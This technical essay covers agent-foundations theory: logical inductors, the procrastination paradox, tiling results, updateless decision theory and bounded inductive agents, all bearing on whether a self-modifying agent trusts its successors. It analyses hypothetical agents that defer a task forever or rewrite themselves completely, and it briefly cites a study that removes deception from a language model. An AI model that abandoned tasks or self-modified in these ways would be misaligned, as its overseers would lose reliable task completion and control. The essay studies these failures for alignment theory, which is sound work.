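Both derivations concern long-run behavior, so finitely many exceptions don't affect them. Suppose we take a logical inductor and set the price of C(n) to 1 on each of the first million days. Every stage in that period then waits. The market is still a logical inductor, and infinitely many later stages still press, so no theorem based on the criterion alone can rule out a million-day delay.

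A better-designed inductor might learn much sooner, but no program can calculate in general how soon. *Logical Induction* leaves the tradeoff between running time and speed of learning as an open problem.

The theorems guarantee even less about a button that needs to be pressed only once. Provability induction and calibration apply to endless lists of sentences, while a one-time task may depend on a single price on a single day. With an open-ended goal, one inductor makes stage 1 press because somebody set its first price to 0, while the inductor constructed above makes every stage wait, even though both satisfy the criterion. With a ten-day goal, stage 1 might wait because of a poor early price, and the next nine stages might do the same. If the button stops working after that, better prices would come too late.

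The stronger form of unbiasedness that comes with good feedback doesn't remove this limit. Finding out whether a stage pressed requires computing that day's price, which may take far longer than an efficient program can run, so the guarantee may cover only a sparse set of days.

### The price of learning from idle days

Changing how the reasoner learns could also repair the open-ended case. After day N, every idle day confirms one more instance of the true claim "every stage after day N waits". A person who had watched a million idle days would probably start to believe it. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* lacks this ability, which the paper calls *Gaifman inductivity*. A reasoner that has it approaches certainty in a true universal claim as it sees more and more instances.

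In the button case, suppose a computable reasoner Q became certain of true universal claims in this way and respected simple implications, and suppose the stages used Q's probabilities with the open-ended rule.

1. Suppose the presses stop after day N. Q's confidence that every later stage waits approaches 1, so its probability for B(N+1) approaches 0.
2. B(n+1) implies B(N+1), so Q's probability for B(n+1) on day n also falls below θ. A stage then presses, which contradicts line 1.
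3. So infinitely many stages press, which makes every B(n+1) provable. But on each of those days, Q gives B(n+1) a probability below θ.

Q gets the button pressed but lacks provability induction, because it never properly learns that the button will keep being pressed. A computable reasoner that respects simple implications can't both get the button pressed and have provability induction, because its stages would have to press both finitely and infinitely often. The inductor's mistake leads it not to press, while Q's leads to extra presses.

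Will Sawin and Abram Demski had found a more general conflict, involving two kinds of sentence, at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. A *Π₁ sentence* has the form "for every x, …", where a finite calculation can check each case, as in "every stage after day N waits". A *Π₂ sentence* has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", as in "after every day there is a later day on which a stage presses".

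According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), Sawin and Demski proved that if a reasoner meets some plausible coherence conditions and its confidence in true Π₁ sentences approaches 1, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences. The result concerns computable distributions, as the title of their report indicates.

*Logical Induction* uses this result to explain why its algorithm can't be Gaifman inductive. No computable process can approximate beliefs that are Gaifman inductive, non-dogmatic and at least weakly coherent. This is why the distribution that Hutter and colleagues proposed, which does learn universal claims, has no computable approximation.

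*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* reaches a related conclusion from philosophy. Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities a learning machine could use. Basing the probabilities on what a theory proves, instead of on what is true of the natural numbers, makes them definable in arithmetic but still not computable. A logical inductor's limiting beliefs are also definable but not computable, and only the prices that approach them are computable.

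For the button alone, Q's mistake is the better one, since an unnecessary press loses 0.05 and failing to press loses everything. But an agent also uses its beliefs for other decisions. "For every task it receives, there is a day on which my successor finishes it" can also be a Π₂ sentence. Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that a reasoner like Q must give some true Π₂ sentences far too low a probability, though not necessarily this one. A designer who used such a reasoner to get the button pressed might find that it also distrusted trustworthy successors.

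## Can an agent acting on such beliefs be shown to trust its successors?

Theorists have proved that such an agent can trust its successors, but only in restricted settings, and none of their trust theorems guarantees that an open-ended task gets done. The self-trust results for logical inductors concern what a later stage will believe, but a stage that leaves the button to its successors also has to trust what they will do, which is harder to establish.

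Demski and colleagues make the aim precise by defining one stage's trust in another relative to the changes it could make. A stage might be content with its successor if the only alternative were to fix one of the successor's actions in advance, yet still prefer to replace the successor with a better program. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier stages trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove those properties, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. For example, maximising expected utility tiles if no stage wants its successors to decide in some other way.

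This definition compares the value the agent expects from leaving a successor alone with the value it expects from changing it. Both expectations can be wrong, so an agent could trust its successors completely while all of them fail. The button problem tests whether a given theorem rules this out.

Reflective oracles would make trust too easy because, as Demski (2024) points out in *Seeking Collaborators*, they give an agent a kind of foresight, and an agent can easily trust a successor whose every action it can foresee. The theorems below therefore concern agents that can't run their successors in advance.

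### Trust over a fixed number of days

Demski credits a limited result for logical inductors to Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher. Eisenstat's agent chooses action 0 or 1 every day, forever. A computable, continuous utility function gives each infinite sequence of actions a value from 0 to 1. On day t, the agent appends either 0 or 1 to the record of its past actions and uses the inductor to estimate the expected utility of each resulting sequence, assuming that the agent will choose all later actions. It takes the action with the higher estimate, or 0 if the estimates are equal.

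The inductor's traders also receive the record. Without it, they might be unable to specify the agent's situation, because there may be no efficient program that reproduces its past actions.

Let B be any efficient program that outputs a list of actions, and let c be any fixed number of days. By the theorem, under an assumption explained below, the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by making its own choices as by following B for c days and then resuming its own choices.

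This would mean little if measured in raw utility. Suppose the action on day k can add at most 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1), which comes to 1 over all days. After 50 days, only about 0.005 is left to gain, so even the worst choices from then on would make little difference. Eisenstat therefore divides every difference in utility by a bound on how much the remaining actions can still change. On this scale, losing half of what can still be gained is a serious loss, however late it happens.

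The proof extends trust one day at a time:

1. The agent takes whichever action has the higher expected utility. Following B for one day and then resuming therefore can't look better than making its own choice.
2. Suppose that following B for k days doesn't look better either, and consider one more day. By the theorem on expected future expectations, today's estimate is about equal to the estimate that the agent expects to make after those k days.
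3. On that later day, the agent will again take whichever action has the higher expected utility. By its estimate then, resuming its own choices is at least as good as following B for another day.
4. Today's agent can therefore conclude that following B for k + 1 days looks no better than following it for k days, and so no better than ignoring B altogether.

Step 3 involves a hypothetical stage whose record contains B's actions instead of the agent's own. The proof requires the assumption that this stage would still be competent. More exactly, for every way of rewriting the last few entries in the record, the expected utility of "I choose an action" must approach that of the specific action the agent would choose, at a rate that some efficient program can bound.

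A hostile environment can violate this assumption. Suppose the environment predicts which of two actions the agent will take, then assigns 0 to that action and 1 to the other. The agent learns to expect 0 from "I choose an action", but it can't predict its own choice, so it expects 0.5 from each specific action. It therefore has a good reason to let something else choose.

### The receding island

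Eisenstat's theorem covers a fixed number of days because its assumption has to hold for every possible rewriting of the record, and each rewriting adds a condition. Ten days give about a thousand conditions, all of which eventually hold. If the number of days grew over time, so would the number of conditions. Suppose one condition is added each day, and the nth holds only from day 2n. On day 200 the proof would need two hundred conditions, but only the first hundred would hold.

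A parable illustrates the difficulty. A swimmer is sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but doesn't fully trust their later self to keep swimming. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying ashore 0.5 and drowning 0, and each hour the swimmer is 99% confident that they will swim for another hour. The chance of arriving is 50.5% if the crossing takes 68 hours and just under 50% if it takes 69. If the island keeps receding, the swimmer eventually stays ashore, even if they would in fact have swum the whole way.

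The swimmer never acts because they are slightly too doubtful of their successors, whereas the button agent's inaction comes from too much confidence in its own. Making an agent trust itself less therefore does not always cure inaction. It would get a button pressed, since one stage can do that alone, but it would not help with a long project, which needs many stages to do their part.

Eisenstat's theorem doesn't apply to the open-ended button, because "somebody eventually presses" is not a continuous utility. The theorem does apply with discounting and no penalty for pressing, but then discounting alone gets the button pressed, whether or not the agent trusts its successors.

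Extending the conclusion to open-ended goals would not help either. The inductor-based agent that remains 96% confident of a later press and loses 0.05 by pressing values its own future choices at 0.96 and the rival plan "press today" at 0.95. It trusts itself over the rival plan, as an extended theorem would require, so it never presses the button.

The rival, B, is also weak, because the proof requires B's actions to be written out in advance, so B can't react to the environment or to the inductor's later prices. If an agent is shown to trust itself only over programs it can fully simulate, we learn little about whether it would trust successors as capable as itself.

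The result is weaker still if the agent remembers only its most recent actions and assumes that it chose the earlier ones in its usual way. Once the agent forgets B's actions, a later stage will misjudge its situation, and today's stage can foresee this. Today's stage therefore trusts later stages only over a period about as long as the agent's memory.

### Copying instead of handing over

A follow-up post, *probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt*, avoids long chains by looking only one step ahead. Its agent chooses an action and a successor program together. The post argues that an expected-utility maximiser always has a best choice in which the successor is another expected-utility maximiser.

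The proof's main idea is that a maximiser can copy another program's actions. Suppose the environment rewards the agent for performing a certain dance, which the agent only half remembers, and some other program knows all the steps. If the agent's next stage can compute that program's next move, it can make the same move and remain a maximiser. If it can't, today's stage might prefer to hand control to the other program. The proof therefore assumes that each stage can compute the next action of every rival it considers.

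It also assumes that the environment is fair, in the sense that learning which action the agent takes isn't itself bad news. The last assumption is a form of self-trust that still holds given new information, meaning that, given some fact φ, today's agent assigns the same expected utility that it thinks tomorrow's agent will assign.

A commenter objected to this last assumption because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that T can't prove, so its later self may not know φ even when φ holds. The post's author replied that φ only had to be something the later self would have settled, such as which action the agent took yesterday, but afterwards became less sure that the assumption holds in general. The proof also relies on exact equalities that an inductor satisfies only in the limit.

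The author didn't know what this agent would do in the procrastination paradox, but the earlier derivations suggest an answer. If pressing the button loses 0.05, a line of maximisers that each hand the button to the next is a line of threshold agents with θ = 0.95. If they have an inductor's beliefs, they press it at most finitely many times. Copying doesn't help, because a rival that would press tomorrow is worth 0.95, but a maximiser that expects a still later press is worth more.

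### Agents that never need to bind themselves

Some decision theories fail to tile because the agent would like to commit itself in advance. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want to force its later self to pay.

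*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent asks which response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In version 1.0, an agent that observes o takes the action a with the highest value of

E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is its utility and E is the expectation under its original beliefs. This agent pays the $10 without having to bind itself.

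Version 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses red or green twice and can't remember its other choice. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with a probability above 2/3, it chooses red. Dai's version 1.1 fixes this by choosing all the responses in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that version 1.1 tiles, but they find the theorem unsatisfying because the single calculation makes every choice, so no stage has to trust another.

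Their more interesting theorem is about version 1.0. It says that the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself to the best action that doesn't, given five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further modifications.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Forcing a response has the same expected utility as behaving identically from the outside, given that the agent would have made that response anyway.
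- *Faith in joint argmax.* The agent expects its later choice to be as good as the best one it could specify now.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the later response it will choose separately is also the one that fits best with its present action.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows version 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will produce.

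Faith in joint argmax is the most demanding assumption. "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. Suppose the agent expects 0.9 if it goes left tomorrow and 0.6 if it goes right, but is too unsure of its own calculations to know which number is higher. If it thinks it is equally likely to pick either, it may expect only 0.75 from "whatever I choose tomorrow". By its own estimate, it would then gain 0.15 by binding itself to go left. The assumption excludes this by requiring the agent to expect at least 0.9 from its later choice before it knows what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

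Suppose this agent has the button. Each day it can press, wait, or wait while binding tomorrow's stage to press. Pressing carries no penalty, and the agent is certain, which a reflective distribution allows, that some stage will press even if today's stage and tomorrow's don't. Waiting has an expected utility of 1 with or without binding tomorrow's stage. The agent therefore doesn't strictly prefer to bind its successor, so it trusts its successor in exactly the theorem's sense. If it breaks ties in favour of waiting without binding, it waits forever and gets 0, although binding tomorrow's stage would have got it 1.

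The five assumptions don't prevent this. They constrain the available modifications and the agent's own expectations, and here every expectation is 1. Faith in joint argmax allows the mistake because it stops the agent from underestimating its later choice but not from overestimating it.

Demski and colleagues think one could relax the limit on self-modification considerably, but not remove it. An agent can't learn how good it is to change itself permanently, whether all at once or through an infinite chain of modifications, because it can't see all the consequences in any finite time. An agent that passes on an open-ended task forever has the same problem.

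The theorem also needs a distribution that assigns probabilities to statements about its own expectations. The reflective distribution could serve but isn't computable, so Demski and colleagues would prefer a logical inductor. But an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs, and an inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that additional coherence conditions would fix this. One of these is a construction by Eisenstat that reinterprets the inductor's daily revisions as ordinary conditional updates.

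According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes the assumptions by dropping the separate class of self-modifying actions with guaranteed effects. Instead, the agent thinks any action might disrupt its own computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026), written in preparation for a further theorem, proposes that we judge a decision theory only on problems where the agent's probabilities match what happens. On this view, a mismatch usually counts in the theory's favour, because it means the agent could never face the problem as described. But Demski allows for exceptions, and the button looks like one. We can describe an agent that gives a later press a probability of 0.96 but never presses, and it fails because its belief doesn't match the outcome. Demski regards the matching requirement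 as a stand-in for a more realistic one, that the agent is guaranteed to learn.

### Checking estimates against rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) offer a guarantee of this kind in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round it picks an option, estimates how much reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for it. The set could be, for example, all the hypotheses that a program can compute within a given time limit.

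A *bounded rational inductive agent* has to meet two requirements:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its average estimate doesn't exceed its average reward.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. It has to follow the hypothesis in some of the rounds, and the total of reward minus promise over those tests must fall without limit.

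Suppose one option is always worth 0.5, and the other is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in that round and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always want to make the opposite one. This resembles the rule "press exactly when no later stage will", which no agent with perfect foresight could follow.

The bounded agent avoids this difficulty. Following the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" always yields the predicted reward, so the agent's estimate can be below 0.5 in only finitely many rounds. Since the agent can't overestimate, its average reward must also approach 0.5, which requires taking the first option in nearly every round. The agent has to keep testing "take the second option and expect 1" because it predicts a higher reward, but each test yields a reward of 0.

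The same reasoning applies to pressing buttons. Suppose a new button appears every day, and the agent gets a reward of 0.95 that day for pressing it and nothing for waiting. The agent learns to press on almost every day, because "press and expect 0.95" predicts the reward correctly, while "wait and expect 1, because a later stage will deal with it" overestimates it by a full point each time the agent tests it.

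With a single button, the testing requirement alone ensures that the agent eventually presses, though the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes. Suppose the reward is 0 on days when the agent doesn't press. An agent that never pressed would have to keep its average estimate close to 0. On infinitely many days, the estimate in "press and expect 1" would then be higher than the agent's own, so the agent would have to test it by pressing.

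The theory needs a reward for every round, but under the open-ended goal, a decision to wait can't be scored on any day while the button remains unpressed. Suppose a designer uses the agent's own forecast as the missing reward. An agent that is certain of a later press then records a reward of 1 every day. Its estimates match its recorded rewards exactly, and no hypothesis can predict more than 1, so the agent never has to test pressing the button.

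A goal with a deadline avoids this problem. If each round lasts ten days and the reward depends on whether somebody pressed during it, a false promise to press lowers the agent's reward at the end of the round. The bounded agent needs a reward where the logical inductor needed a proof, and a failure to press when there is no deadline produces neither.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider only agents that seek the highest reward in the present round, whatever the effect on later rounds. Such an agent doesn't plan for its successors, so the theory by itself doesn't prove anything about whether an agent can trust them.

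### Learning that later choices are good

A 2026 web note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, combines the two approaches. Its site identifies the author only as Ed, a PhD student in mathematics. The author is almost certainly Eduard Kapelko, because the site also lists an experiment on removing deception from a language model that matches the one in Kapelko (2025), *Cyclic Ablation*.

Kapelko begins by allowing faith in joint argmax to fail by some amount ε. In the example above, the agent expected 0.75 from a later choice that was worth 0.9, so ε is 0.15. The error enters the proof of the trust theorem only once, and nothing later magnifies it. The agent therefore expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself.

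The agent can learn how good its later choices will be, so it no longer has to know this at the outset. It faces the same pair of decisions repeatedly, and each combination of a present action and a later response has a fixed average value. If the rewards reveal these values, a bounded inductive agent comes to choose combinations whose average value approaches the best available. The error in faith in joint argmax shrinks to 0 on average, as does the agent's incentive to modify itself.

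"On average" still allows infinitely many exceptions. Suppose the agent strongly wants to modify itself on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, but on no other day. That is ten days in the first thousand and twenty in the first million, so the average approaches 0, even though the agent never permanently stops wanting to modify itself. This matters little if the modification changes only one response, but an agent that could rewrite itself completely would need only one such day to do it.

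The result also needs a condition on how the two decisions are related. One version assumes that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to the other. Another replaces this assumption with a condition the agent can check for itself, but the agent may then settle for less than the best achievable outcome. The strongest version requires the agent to commit to exploring, by trying every combination infinitely often but on a proportion of days that shrinks to 0.

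An agent has a good independent reason to explore. Demski notes that it has little evidence about actions it rarely takes, so an unlucky starting belief can make it avoid a good action indefinitely. Exploration also directly makes the agent press the button if pressing is one of the actions it has to try. But this doesn't depend on trust, because the agent is following a rule that overrides its judgement. Its press is much like that of the agent that sometimes hits the button by accident.

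Exploration also breaks the proof in *probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt*, which requires the successor to always take the action it considers best. But the proof also relies on the successor's expectations about actions it never takes, and these become unreliable without exploration.

In these results, the agent and its successors share one set of beliefs or one learning process. Kapelko leaves open what happens when the successor runs a separate inductor with its own prices. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, describes a similar problem as Demski's current focus. One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorems don't answer this, because they compare a single inductor's prices on different days.
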